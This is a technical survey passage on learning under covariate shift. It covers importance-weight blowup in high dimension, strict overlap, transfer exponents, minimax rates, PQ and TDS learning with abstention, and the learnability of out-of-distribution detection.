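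The second moment somewhat overestimates the sample size needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting the necessary and sufficient sample size is about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ is the average of $\log w$ over the target. The logarithm reduces the influence of the rare huge weights that dominate the second moment. In the Gaussian example the divergence is $0.045d$, so the required sample size at $d=100$ is about 90 rather than 8,100. At $d=1{,}000$ it is $3.5\times10^{19}$, which is still impractical.

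The problem comes from many small shifts adding up, not from the number of coordinates itself. If only one coordinate shifts by 0.3, the second moment is 1.09 for any $d$. Raw data such as pixels have many coordinates in which small shifts can occur.

### What strict overlap rules out

Many theorems avoid large weights by assuming that the density ratio is bounded. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out what this assumption implies. They studied treated and untreated patients, but the same mathematics applies to source and target. Their form of the assumption is called strict overlap. If source and target inputs are mixed in equal numbers, it means that, for every input $x$, the probability that $x$ came from the target lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. For $\eta=0.1$, this is equivalent to a density ratio between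 1/9 and 9.

Such a bound limits how far apart the two means can be. If $b_{\min}\le w\le b_{\max}$, then $(w-b_{\min})(b_{\max}-w)$ is never negative. Taking its average over the source, where $w$ has mean 1, gives

$$\mathbb E_S[w^2]-1\le(1-b_{\min})(b_{\max}-1).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the distance between the means is at most the square root of this number times the source's largest standard deviation in any direction. For $\eta=0.1$ and uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance, the distance is at most 2.67. This limit does not grow with the number of coordinates, so the average gap per coordinate is at most $2.67/\sqrt d$, which is 0.84 for ten coordinates and 0.08 for a thousand. The means can differ by 0.3 in every coordinate only if there are at most 79 coordinates. More data cannot change the limit, because it applies to the distributions themselves.

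Strict overlap with $\eta=0.1$ also means that no discriminator can tell source from target with more than 90% accuracy, however many coordinates it uses. The best discriminator in the Gaussian example with a thousand coordinates exceeds this limit, making only about one mistake in a million.

Even in one dimension, if source and target are both normal, strict overlap forces them to be identical, as D'Amour and colleagues point out. This is because the logarithm of the density ratio between two different normal distributions grows without limit for inputs far from the centre. Yet a shift of 0.3 in one coordinate reduces the effective sample size of importance weighting by only 9%, so strict overlap is a much stronger condition than accurate reweighting requires.

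There are two ways around the limit on the means. If the coordinates are highly correlated, the largest standard deviation can grow like $\sqrt d$, and the bound stops shrinking. If the source and target differ only through a low-dimensional summary of the input, overlap in that summary is enough. Neither condition is safe to assume by default. D'Amour and colleagues also note that recording more about each case makes it more plausible that the inputs account for every relevant difference, but makes overlap less plausible. The same tradeoff applies to covariate shift.

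### Density ratios without an upper limit

Recent work therefore drops the bound on the ratio. In *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) studied when a predictor trained on the source needs no reweighting. If the ratio never exceeds $B$, the predictor's mean squared error on the target is at most $B$ times that on the source. They proved that if the ratio is unbounded but its tail is no heavier than exponential, a factor of $\log N$ suffices in place of $B$, up to a small remainder, where $N$ is the number of labelled source examples. A Gaussian mean shift violates this tail condition but satisfies a weaker one, under which the factor is of the order of $\exp(c\sqrt{\log N})$ and grows more slowly than any positive power of $N$. In their simulations, a predictor trained on unweighted source data sometimes outperformed reweighted predictors that used the true density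 ratio.

These results are useful in low dimension, but their constants, which do not depend on $N$, can depend on the dimension. The Gaussian case requires the ratio to grow no faster than $\exp(m\|x\|_\infty)$, where $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest coordinate in absolute value. In the example above, $m$ is $0.3d$.

When reweighting is necessary, the ratio usually has to come from data. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate the relative ratio

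$$\phi(x)=\frac{w(x)}{\alpha w(x)+1-\alpha},$$

which compares the target with a mixture of source and target and never exceeds $1/\alpha$. They then cut off the largest values and convert the result back into an estimate of $w$. With enough unlabelled inputs, the reweighted predictor converges almost as fast as it would with the true ratio. In the least smooth case that the theorem covers, "enough" is of the order of the square of the number of labelled examples, or a hundred million unlabelled inputs for ten thousand labels. The error bound also contains the square root of a moment of $w$ of order higher than 2. If the second moment is $10^{39}$, that factor is above $10^{19}$, and the bound is vacuous at any realistic sample size.

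### Transfer exponents and convergence rates

A better method than reweighting might avoid these difficulties. Minimax theory provides a way to check, because it bounds how fast any method's worst-case error over a stated class of problems can shrink as the sample grows.

Methods such as nearest neighbours predict the label of an input from labelled examples close to it, so they need enough source data near each target input. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this with a transfer exponent $\gamma$. It is the smallest number for which, with some constant $C>0$,

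$$P_S\big(B(x,r)\big)\ \ge\ C\,r^{\gamma}\,P_T\big(B(x,r)\big)$$

for essentially all target inputs $x$ and every radius $r$, where $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$ and distances are scaled so that the whole space has diameter 1. A bounded density ratio gives $\gamma=0$. For a source spread over a cube and a target confined to a flat slice through it, $\gamma$ is 1, because the source mass of a small ball shrinks by one more power of $r$ than its target mass. In general, a $d$-dimensional target inside a $D$-dimensional source has $\gamma=D-d$. If part of the target lies outside the source support, $\gamma$ is infinite.

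The exponent $\gamma$ is finite from the cube to the slice, so transfer is possible in that direction even though no density ratio exists and the discrepancy of linear classifiers is at least 1/2. In the reverse direction, $\gamma$ is infinite.

The exponent determines how much a source label is worth. Suppose the labelling rule has smoothness $\beta\le1$, where $\beta=1$ means that it is Lipschitz, and the target is spread evenly over $d$ dimensions. Then $n$ source labels are worth about

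$$n^{(2\beta+d)/(2\beta+d+\gamma)}$$

target labels, leaving constants aside. With $\beta=1$ and $d=2$, a million source labels are worth about 63,000 target labels when $\gamma=1$, 100 when $\gamma=8$, and a single one when $\gamma=998$. The lower bounds of Kpotufe and Martinet hold even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so a better estimate of the density ratio would not help.

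Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, found a similar limit for training data with a large majority group and a small minority group, tested on equal numbers of both. When the groups hardly overlap, the gap to the best possible error in the worst case shrinks no faster than $n_{\min}^{-1/3}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, however many majority examples there are. This holds even for one-dimensional inputs and a Lipschitz labelling rule. Discarding the surplus majority data achieves the same rate. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, this removed 97% of the training set and gave an accuracy of 85.6% on the worst group, against 86.9% for the best method. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, the figures were 68.9% and 78.0%, so the extra data were useful there.

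### Why smoothness cannot replace coverage

Transfer exponents become infinite when inputs have no upper limit, as Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, observes. His substitute, the integrability index $g$, is the point up to which the average of $p_S(x)^{-g}$ over the target stays finite. Here a larger value means easier transfer. For a learner with only source labels, the mean squared error on the target shrinks, up to logarithms, like

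$$n^{-\min\{g,\;2\beta/(2\beta+d)\}}.$$

The first term in the minimum is the limit set by transfer. The second is the usual rate without shift, which is already very slow in high dimension.

Exponential distributions show where that limit comes from. Let the source density be $e^{-x}$ and the target density $\tfrac14e^{-x/4}$ on the positive numbers, so $g=1/4$. The largest of a million source examples is typically near $x=\ln 10^6\approx13.8$, and about 3% of the target lies beyond it. The sample contains no information about the labelling rule there, so the squared error can fall only about as fast as this unseen share, which is $n^{-1/4}$. Without shift, the rate for the same Lipschitz rule would be $n^{-2/3}$. With a million examples, that is 0.0001 instead of 0.03.

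A smoother labelling rule does not help, because it can still bend away after the last example, like the smooth curves that match the sine on the training window. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, turned this into a theorem about estimating averages over the target, such as the target error of a fixed predictor. The class of problems has an exponent $a$ between 0 and 1 for which the integrals

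$$\int\frac{p_T(x)^2}{p_S(x)^a}\,dx\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)^{a/2}}\,dx$$

stay below fixed limits. For $a=1$, the first integral is the second moment of the density ratio. On the worst problem in the class, every estimator has a mean squared error of at least a constant times

$$\frac{1}{n^{a}(\ln n)^2},$$

however many bounded derivatives the labelling rule has. In the exponential example $a$ can come arbitrarily close to 1/2. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, a million examples then give a typical error of about 0.03, compared with 0.001 at the ordinary rate.

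Good transfer is not enough either. Viel proves that an estimator based on nearby source examples reaches the ordinary rate when the second moment is finite and a related condition holds, but only if the labelling rule has smoothness of at least $d/2$. For $d=20$, the estimator has to fit a polynomial of degree 9 around each target input. This polynomial has just over ten million coefficients, so the fit requires at least that many neighbours.

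### Data near a low-dimensional set

The usual reply is that real data vary in fewer dimensions than they are recorded in. Suppose ten latent factors generate each image through an invertible mixing function, and the target shifts each factor by 0.3 standard deviations. The density ratio of an image equals the density ratio of its latent factors, so its second moment is about 2.5 for any number of pixels. Similarly, the convergence rates in Viel's theorems depend on the intrinsic dimensions of the source and target, which are the dimensions of the sets on which they lie, and the estimator does not need them as inputs.

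This works if source and target lie on the same set. If every pixel also has independent normal noise, and the new camera is brighter by 0.3 standard deviations of that noise, then for any fixed scene the second moment over 27,648 pixels is again above $10^{1080}$, although nobody could see the difference. A predictor that ignores overall brightness would be unaffected, but weights computed from raw pixels would be useless. Without noise, a thin source set can miss the target entirely, which makes $\gamma$ infinite.

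Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, studied an intermediate case. A manifold is a smooth curved surface of some dimension $d$. In their setting the target lies within a distance of order $\rho$ of such a surface, while the source fills the surrounding $D$-dimensional space. The learner has $n$ source labels and $m$ target labels and estimates the labelling rule at a target input. Define

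$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=n^{(2\beta+d)/(2\beta+D)}+m,\qquad \kappa=n_{\mathrm{eff}}^{-1/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The best achievable mean squared error changes its form when $\rho$ passes the threshold $\kappa$:

$$\text{error}\asymp\begin{cases}n_{\mathrm{eff}}^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} & \text{if }\rho\ll\kappa,\\[4pt]\big(n+m\,\rho^{-(D-d)}\big)^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)} & \text{if }\rho\gg\kappa.\end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, target labels reduce the error at the fast $d$-dimensional rate, as if the target lay exactly on the manifold. Source labels reduce it only at the slow rate of the surrounding space, since with $m=0$ the first line becomes $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)}$. For $\beta=1$, $d=2$ and a million source labels, the formula gives an error of 0.1 when $D=10$ and 0.97 when $D=1{,}000$. Adding ten thousand target labels lowers the error to 0.01 in both cases, provided that $\rho$ is well below 0.1.

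Above the threshold, the distance from the manifold dominates the error. With $D=1{,}000$ and $\rho=0.2$, increasing the number of target labels from ten thousand to a hundred million reduces the error only from 0.040 to 0.039. The threshold falls as the sample grows, so a deviation that is harmless in a small sample can limit accuracy in a large one. These figures are calculated with all constants set to 1, and the theorem treats $D$ as fixed, so they show how the formula behaves but do not predict the error of a real system.

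The theorem assumes that a single smooth map generates the manifold from $d$ coordinates without collapsing or infinitely stretching any direction, and that the deviations are spread over all $D$ dimensions with a density bounded away from zero. The learner does not need to know the map or which examples come from the source, but the basic estimator requires $\beta$ and $d$, which determine the size of the neighbourhood to average over.

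Wang and colleagues give a version that estimates both the dimension $d$ and the smoothness $\beta$. The number of points within distance $r$ grows like $r^d$, so the method estimates $d$ by comparing the distances to the $k$-th and $k/2$-th nearest neighbours. For $\beta$, it compares estimates from different neighbourhood sizes and keeps the smoothest setting consistent with the others. The method needs a known range for $\beta$, its guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, and the proof covers only deviations well below the threshold.

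The source must also have positive density in every direction around the target input. A source of natural images that itself lies near a thin set does not obviously meet this condition, so the theorem does not settle the case where people most often use the manifold reply.

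## Learners that may refuse to predict

A learner that must label every target input has to guess wherever the source data gave it no information. If it is allowed to refuse, it can keep its error low for any distribution of target inputs. However, it may refuse to label most target inputs, and working out when to refuse can take an impractical amount of computation.

Except where labels are noisy, the results on refusal assume that a single labelling rule $f$ from the hypothesis class is correct on both source and target. This is covariate shift with $\lambda=0$. A learner that must always predict can still fail under this assumption, because other rules in the class may match $f$ on the source but differ from it on the target.

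### Refusing single inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning, named after their symbols for the source distribution, $P$, and the target distribution, $Q$. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It outputs a predictor $h$ and a selector $g$, where $g(x)=1$ means that it predicts on $x$ and $g(x)=0$ that it refuses. For every source, every target and every $f$ in the class, two conditions must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$:

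$$\Pr\nolimits_T[h(x)\neq f(x)\ \text{and}\ g(x)=1]\le\epsilon,\qquad \Pr\nolimits_S[g(x)=0]\le\epsilon.$$

The first condition measures mistakes as a share of all target inputs, not of the accepted ones. With $\epsilon=0.01$, a learner that accepts only 1% of target inputs could be wrong on every input it accepts.

The second condition limits refusals on the source because no general limit on target refusals is possible. The refusal rate on the target is at most the rate on the source plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 1 when the supports are disjoint. It is also above 0.99999 for the two normal distributions that differ by 0.3 standard deviations in each of a thousand coordinates, so in that case the learner may refuse practically the whole target.

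An interval on the line shows why the learner needs the unlabelled target inputs. Suppose $f$ is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 outside. If the source sample includes positive examples, only the inputs between the outermost positives and the nearest negatives are in doubt. The learner can refuse to predict on those and avoid all errors. If every source example is negative, the interval must fit into one of the gaps between them, but the labels do not show which. The learner then predicts 0 everywhere except in gaps that contain more than $k$ target inputs, where it refuses. It makes at most $k$ mistakes on the target sample, because all positive inputs lie in the same gap.

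The choice of $k$ balances errors against refusals. With $n$ source examples and $n$ target inputs, at most $n/k$ gaps can contain more than $k$ target inputs, and a gap rarely has a source probability much above $\ln n/n$. The refusal rate on the source is therefore at most about $\ln n/k$, and the error on the target sample is at most $k/n$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $k=300$, both are about 3%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that, for a class of VC dimension $V$, errors and refusals together are of the order of $\sqrt{V/n}$ up to logarithms, and that no learner does better in the worst case. Without shift, the error falls much faster, roughly as $V/n$.

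Their general algorithm, Rejectron, first trains $h$ on the source. It then searches the class for a predictor $c$ that agrees with $h$ on the source examples but disagrees with it on many of the accepted target inputs, and it refuses to predict wherever $h$ and $c$ differ. It repeats this until no such $c$ remains. If $h$ still made many mistakes on the accepted inputs, $f$ would be such a $c$, so the search could not have ended.

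The guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows $h$ chooses the target inputs. The adversary can find one mistake and repeat it many times, which defeats any selector fixed in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this attack in a small experiment on handwritten letters, and a simple variant of the algorithm rejected mostly the repeated mistakes. They also warn that refusals can fall unevenly on different groups, in which case collecting more diverse training data is better than refusing.

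Rejectron needs only a modest amount of data, but each search must find the member of the class that makes the fewest mistakes on a labelled sample. This problem is NP-hard even for very simple classes.

### Refusing the whole target

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for guarantees that a computer can obtain quickly. In their model, called TDS learning, the learner receives the same data but refuses all or nothing. It either rejects the target as a whole or accepts it and outputs a predictor $h$ for every input. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must satisfy

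- soundness: if it accepts, then $\mathrm{err}_T(h)\le\epsilon$;
- completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

In the agnostic case, where no rule in the class has zero error on both the training and test distributions, soundness allows an error of $O(\lambda)+\epsilon$. Klivans and colleagues show that some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable.

A learner could satisfy both soundness and completeness by rejecting whenever the distributions differ at all, but detecting every difference takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension. An efficient TDS learner must therefore limit its checks to differences that could raise its predictor's error.

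Any PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner. The TDS learner runs the PQ learner and measures how often its selector refuses on target inputs. If refusals are rare, it accepts, because the total error on the target is at most the refusal rate plus the rate of mistakes on accepted inputs. If refusals are frequent, it rejects. Without shift, the second PQ condition ensures that refusals are rare, so the TDS learner accepts, as completeness requires.

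### Matching moments

A halfspace is a linear classifier that predicts $+1$ if $w\cdot x\ge\tau$ for some direction $w$ and threshold $\tau$, and $-1$ otherwise. One TDS algorithm learns halfspaces in two steps when the source is standard normal in $d$ dimensions.

1. Estimate the target's moments up to degree $2k$, which are the averages of products of at most $2k$ coordinates, such as $x_1x_2^2$. Reject if any of them differs noticeably from its known value under the source.
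2. Otherwise fit a polynomial $p$ of degree $k$ to the source labels by least squares, and predict the sign of $p(x)$.

The proof uses two further polynomials of degree $k$ that enclose the true rule, $p_\downarrow(x)\le f(x)\le p_\uparrow(x)$ for every $x$, and whose gap is small on the source, $\mathbb E_S[(p_\uparrow-p_\downarrow)^2]\le\epsilon$. The algorithm does not need to find this pair, which only has to exist. Where the sign of $p$ is wrong, $f$ and $p$ differ by at least 1, so the target error is at most $\mathbb E_T[(f-p)^2]$. At every input,

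$$(f-p)^2\le2(f-p_\downarrow)^2+2(p_\downarrow-p)^2\le2(p_\uparrow-p_\downarrow)^2+2(p_\downarrow-p)^2.$$

The right-hand side is a polynomial of degree at most $2k$, so its average is nearly the same on the target as on the source once the moments match. On the source, the first term contributes at most $2\epsilon$. Since $p$ fits the labels at least as well as $p_\downarrow$ does, both lie within a mean squared distance of $\epsilon$ from $f$, so the second term contributes at most $8\epsilon$. The target error is therefore at most $10\epsilon$ plus sampling error.

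The inequality $p_\downarrow\le f\le p_\uparrow$ holds at every input, so the argument needs no assumption about the target inputs. It does need an assumption about the source distribution, because the gap between the two polynomials is averaged over that distribution, and proving that the average is small requires knowledge of it.

A halfspace with a rare positive side makes this concrete. Suppose 100,000 source examples all have label $-1$. With 95% confidence, the positive side has a source probability of at most 0.003%, and for a normal source this puts the boundary at least four standard deviations from the centre. The direction $w$ remains unknown. But if all target moments up to degree 8 match, then $\mathbb E_T[(w\cdot x)^8]=105$ for every direction of unit length, and Markov's inequality gives

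$$\Pr\nolimits_T[w\cdot x\ge4]\le\frac{105}{4^8}\approx0.0016.$$

Predicting $-1$ everywhere then has a target error of at most 0.16%. If the source distribution were unknown, the absence of positive examples would not show how far away the boundary is.

The number of moments up to degree 8 grows from 43,758 in ten dimensions to more than $10^{19}$ in a thousand. The test is also strict. A camera that produces brighter images changes the first moments, so the algorithm rejects.

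### Filtering inputs for a known source

Polynomials also help a learner refuse to predict on individual inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient PQ algorithms for fixed source distributions such as the normal distribution. These algorithms require a small average squared gap between the enclosing polynomials. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) requires only a small average gap, without the square.

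Their algorithm looks for polynomials whose average is far larger on the accepted target inputs than on the source, checking separately where $h$ predicts each label. When it finds one, it refuses the inputs at which the polynomial is large, which removes much more of the target than of the source. It cannot match the moments of the accepted inputs to those of the source, because the two sometimes have to differ. If the source is uniform between $-1$ and 1 and the target uniform between 0 and 1, the selector must accept almost everything between 0 and 1 to avoid refusing too much of the source, so the accepted inputs keep a mean near $1/2$, whereas the source has mean 0.

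The weaker condition on the gap greatly reduces the running time for DNF formulas, which are an "or" of several "and" conditions on yes/no features. When the source is uniform over all combinations of $d$ features, the running time for a formula with $s$ "and" conditions falls from $d^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$, at constant error and refusal rates.

Noisy labels force a tradeoff between errors and refusals. Let the predictor that achieves $\lambda$ have source error $\lambda_S$ and target error $\lambda_T$, and let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the smallest source error in the class. If the learner may refuse a share $\eta$ of the source, Chandrasekaran and colleagues bound its error on accepted target inputs, again as a share of the whole target, by

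$$\lambda_T+\frac{\lambda_S+\mathrm{opt}}{\eta}+\epsilon.$$

For $\lambda_S=\mathrm{opt}=0.01$, the middle term is 0.2 when $\eta=0.1$ and 0.14 when $\eta=0.14$. Better algorithms cannot remove this loss, because in some simple examples either the error or the refusal rate must be on the order of $\sqrt{\lambda_S}$.

### The two models are equivalent when the source is arbitrary

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that any efficient TDS learner that works for every source distribution yields an efficient PQ learner. Under that requirement, rejecting the target as a whole is no easier than deciding about each input.

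If the TDS learner accepts, its predictor has low error on the whole target, and the selector can accept every input. The harder case is a learner that rejects at least 2% of the time when given $m$ target inputs. Given $m$ source inputs instead, it would reject at most 1% of the time. Replacing the source inputs with target inputs one at a time therefore lowers the probability of acceptance by at least 0.01 in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by $0.01/m$ or more. With the other inputs fixed at suitable values, the learner's decision at that step becomes a weak distinguisher, a rule that uses a single input to distinguish source from target slightly better than chance.

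To combine many weak distinguishers into a strong one, Klivans, Patel and colleagues split the space of inputs into regions and run the TDS learner on the source and target inputs in each. Ordinary boosting, which trains each new rule on a reweighted version of the data, fails because the TDS learner may accept one of the reweighted targets. Its predictor would then be accurate on that artificial distribution but perhaps not on the real one.

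- If the learner accepts, they use its predictor in that region.
- If hardly any source inputs fall in the region, the selector refuses there, which costs few refusals on the source.
- If hardly any target inputs fall in it, any prediction will do.
- Otherwise the learner rejects, and they use the resulting weak distinguisher to divide the region further.

After about $m^2\log(1/\epsilon)$ rounds, nearly all the remaining inputs are in regions dominated by one of the two distributions. The regions do not overlap, so the errors within them, weighted by their target probabilities, add up to the total error.

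This result means that known hardness results for PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. Kalai and Kanade (2021) showed in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that PQ learning is as hard as reliable agnostic learning, in which a predictor must make almost no mistakes of one kind, such as false alarms. TDS learning of halfspaces to error $\epsilon$ from an arbitrary source is therefore at least as hard as learning an intersection of about $1/\epsilon$ halfspaces without shift. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning even the intersection of two halfspaces. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning intersections of polynomially many halfspaces requires nearly exponential time.

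The problem remains hard even with a margin, meaning that no input lies very close to the boundary. Simple "and" conditions on yes/no features are halfspaces with a margin, and TDS learning them is as hard as learning DNF formulas, another problem that has been open for decades. All these results depend on unproved assumptions about computation, and they concern computing time, not the amount of data, since Rejectron needs only polynomially many examples.

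### An escape through membership queries

The hardness disappears for halfspaces if the learner can make membership queries before it sees the target, which means it can query the correct label of any point it chooses. Suppose first that the boundary passes through the origin, that $w$ has length 1 and that all inputs lie on the unit sphere. The learner draws random points $x$ from a normal distribution, queries their labels and averages $f(x)\,x$. By symmetry this average points along $w$, so with enough queries and suitable scaling it gives an estimate $\hat w$ within $\gamma/3$ of $w$. The learner predicts the sign of $\hat w\cdot x$ if $|\hat w\cdot x|\ge2\gamma/3$ and refuses otherwise. Its predictions are then always correct, and it accepts every input at least $\gamma$ from the boundary.

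An arbitrary source may have almost all of its inputs near the boundary. Klivans, Patel and colleagues therefore first apply a Forster transform, a change of coordinates that moves a reasonable share of the inputs away from any such boundary. They label those inputs and repeat on the rest. Each round labels at least $1/(4d)$ of the remaining inputs, so about $4d\ln(2/\epsilon)$ rounds are enough, or roughly 2,100 for $d=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. A few more steps extend the method to boundaries that do not pass through the origin.

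The method needs exact answers at points that may look nothing like real data. If the inputs are images, most of these points are noise, and no pathologist could say whether they show a tumour.

### Running times for halfspaces under a normal source

Moment matching has the best known running time for agnostic TDS learning of halfspaces when the source is normal. The lower bounds apply to statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages of functions they choose. This class includes gradient descent and moment matching, but not every algorithm. In the table, $\tilde O$ and $\tilde\Omega$ omit constant and logarithmic factors.

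| Requirement if the learner accepts | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Target error at most $\lambda+\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$ | $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ | $d^{\tilde\Omega(\log(1/\epsilon))}$ |
| Shift multiaccuracy error at most $\epsilon$ | $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ | $d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$ |

Stavropoulos proved the lower bound in the second row. The requirement in that row is stronger, since it implies a target error of at most $\lambda+\epsilon$, so the bound does not apply to the first row. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $d=1{,}000$, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored, the upper bound is $10^{300}$ steps and the two lower bounds are about $10^7$ and $10^{30}$.

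The older requirement is hard to analyse because it is lenient. Without shift, it allows an error of $3\,\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$, and polynomial-time algorithms already achieve $(1+\mu)\,\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$ for any constant $\mu>0$. Known hardness results for ordinary agnostic learning apply to an error of $\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$, which takes statistical-query algorithms time $d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon^2)}$. Under Stavropoulos's requirement, a TDS learner with tolerance $\epsilon$ gives an agnostic learner of this kind, but with tolerance of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, so the $1/\epsilon^2$ in the exponent of the lower bound becomes $1/\epsilon$. The gap in the second row may therefore be due to the proof and not to the problem.

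Easier versions of the problem can be solved much faster. If some halfspace makes no errors on source or target, the algorithm of Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan takes time $d^{O(\log(1/\epsilon))}$. It first checks whether the source sample contains both labels. If so, it estimates the boundary precisely and checks that few target inputs lie near it. If the sample contains only one label, it uses moment matching, as in the example with the rare positive side. For halfspaces through the origin, the running time is polynomial in $d/\epsilon$ even with noisy labels, if an error of $O(\lambda)+\epsilon$ is acceptable.

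### From halfspaces to deep networks

A halfspace is a single artificial neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum. A network with one hidden layer of $\ell$ threshold units can compute any intersection of $\ell$ halfspaces. For such intersections, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan give a running time of $d^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\epsilon^2)}$ when the source distribution is normal. With 256 units, the $\ell^6$ in the exponent is $2.8\times10^{14}$. The lower bound for intersections has an exponent of only about $\log\ell+1/\epsilon$, so the running time actually needed may be far below the upper bound.

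Natural images do not follow a normal distribution, and their actual distribution is not known in any useful form. Stavropoulos lists a 2025 extension to neural networks among the positive results for TDS learning, but all of these results depend on structural assumptions about the source. One could apply the halfspace algorithms to the last layer of a trained network, which is a linear classifier on learned features, but the source features would have to follow a suitable distribution. $\lambda$ could also be large, as with any learned representation.

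Sample size is a separate obstacle. The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its members can match random labels on $m$ source inputs. Stavropoulos proved that this quantity determines, up to a polynomial, how many examples are needed to meet his requirement. If a class of networks can still match random labels on a million images, his upper bound gives no guarantee at that sample size, and his lower bound shows only that about a thousand examples are necessary, ignoring constants. The bounds therefore leave open whether such networks could ever have a TDS guarantee at a realistic sample size.

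### Detecting unfamiliar inputs without seeing the target

PQ and TDS learners see unlabelled target inputs before they decide what to refuse, but in out-of-distribution detection the learner sees only source data and must later flag each input that comes from a different distribution. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when this is possible. They assume that the source contains $K$ known classes and that an unknown share $\alpha$ of the test inputs belongs to none of them. A detector should sort familiar inputs into their classes and assign all others to class $K+1$. The problem is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest in the hypothesis class as the sample grows, at a single rate for all permitted pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

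Their necessary condition follows from the fact that the training data carry no information about $\alpha$. The algorithm's output must be nearly optimal for every $\alpha$ at once, including the extremes at which all inputs are familiar or all are unfamiliar. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{out}}$ for the errors on the two kinds of input. Then every permitted pair must satisfy

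$$\min_{h}\big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{in}}(h)+\alpha\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{out}}(h)\big]=(1-\alpha)\min_h\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{in}}(h)+\alpha\min_h\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{out}}(h),$$

where each minimum may be a limit that no single $h$ reaches. In other words, the class must allow both errors to be as small as possible together.

Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs breaks this condition. Suppose there is one known class, with familiar inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and unfamiliar ones uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. Always answering "familiar" gives $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{in}}=0$ and always answering "unfamiliar" gives $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{out}}=0$, so the right-hand side is zero. But for $\alpha=1/2$ the left-hand side is 0.25, because half of all inputs fall between 0.5 and 1, where either answer is wrong half the time. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is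 not learnable when the permitted pairs include all distributions.

Fang and colleagues also prove impossibility theorems for the case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. In that case, detection with fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images form a finite set, but there are about $10^{66{,}583}$ possible images with 27,648 colour values of 256 levels each. A learner could succeed by flagging everything it has not yet seen, but it would need an impractically large sample. The results are more favourable under narrower assumptions, for example when the set of possible source distributions is finite and the class of detectors is compatible with them. They advise against expecting one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

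### Learnability without a fixed sample size

Detectors nevertheless work reasonably well on many benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, trace part of the conflict to the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every permitted pair of distributions. Non-uniform learnability lets the sample size depend on the source. The learner must still stop and reach the required accuracy, but the number of examples it needs is not known in advance.

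This relaxation does not help if the only assumption is that the supports are disjoint. Suppose a learner sees a sample from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and correctly accepts most of that interval. Now suppose the source is instead a vast number of separate points in the interval, and the unfamiliar inputs fill the gaps between them. A sample from this source looks the same, so the learner again accepts most of the interval and fails to flag most unfamiliar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri used a theorem of this kind to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

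Stronger assumptions make detection non-uniformly learnable in several cases.

| Assumption, in addition to disjoint supports | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| The supports are more than a distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the source support has bounded diameter |
| One of the two densities is Hölder continuous, so it cannot change abruptly | Yes | Yes, if the source support has bounded diameter |
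| The source support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The source support is convex and the source has a density | Yes | No, even with bounded diameter |

The basic method accepts an input only if the assumptions and the sample together prove that it is not unfamiliar. When the supports are more than $\tau$ apart, no input within $\tau$ of a source example can be unfamiliar, so the learner accepts those inputs and flags the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it can estimate the share of familiar inputs it flags by testing on fresh source data. It draws more examples until that share is small enough.

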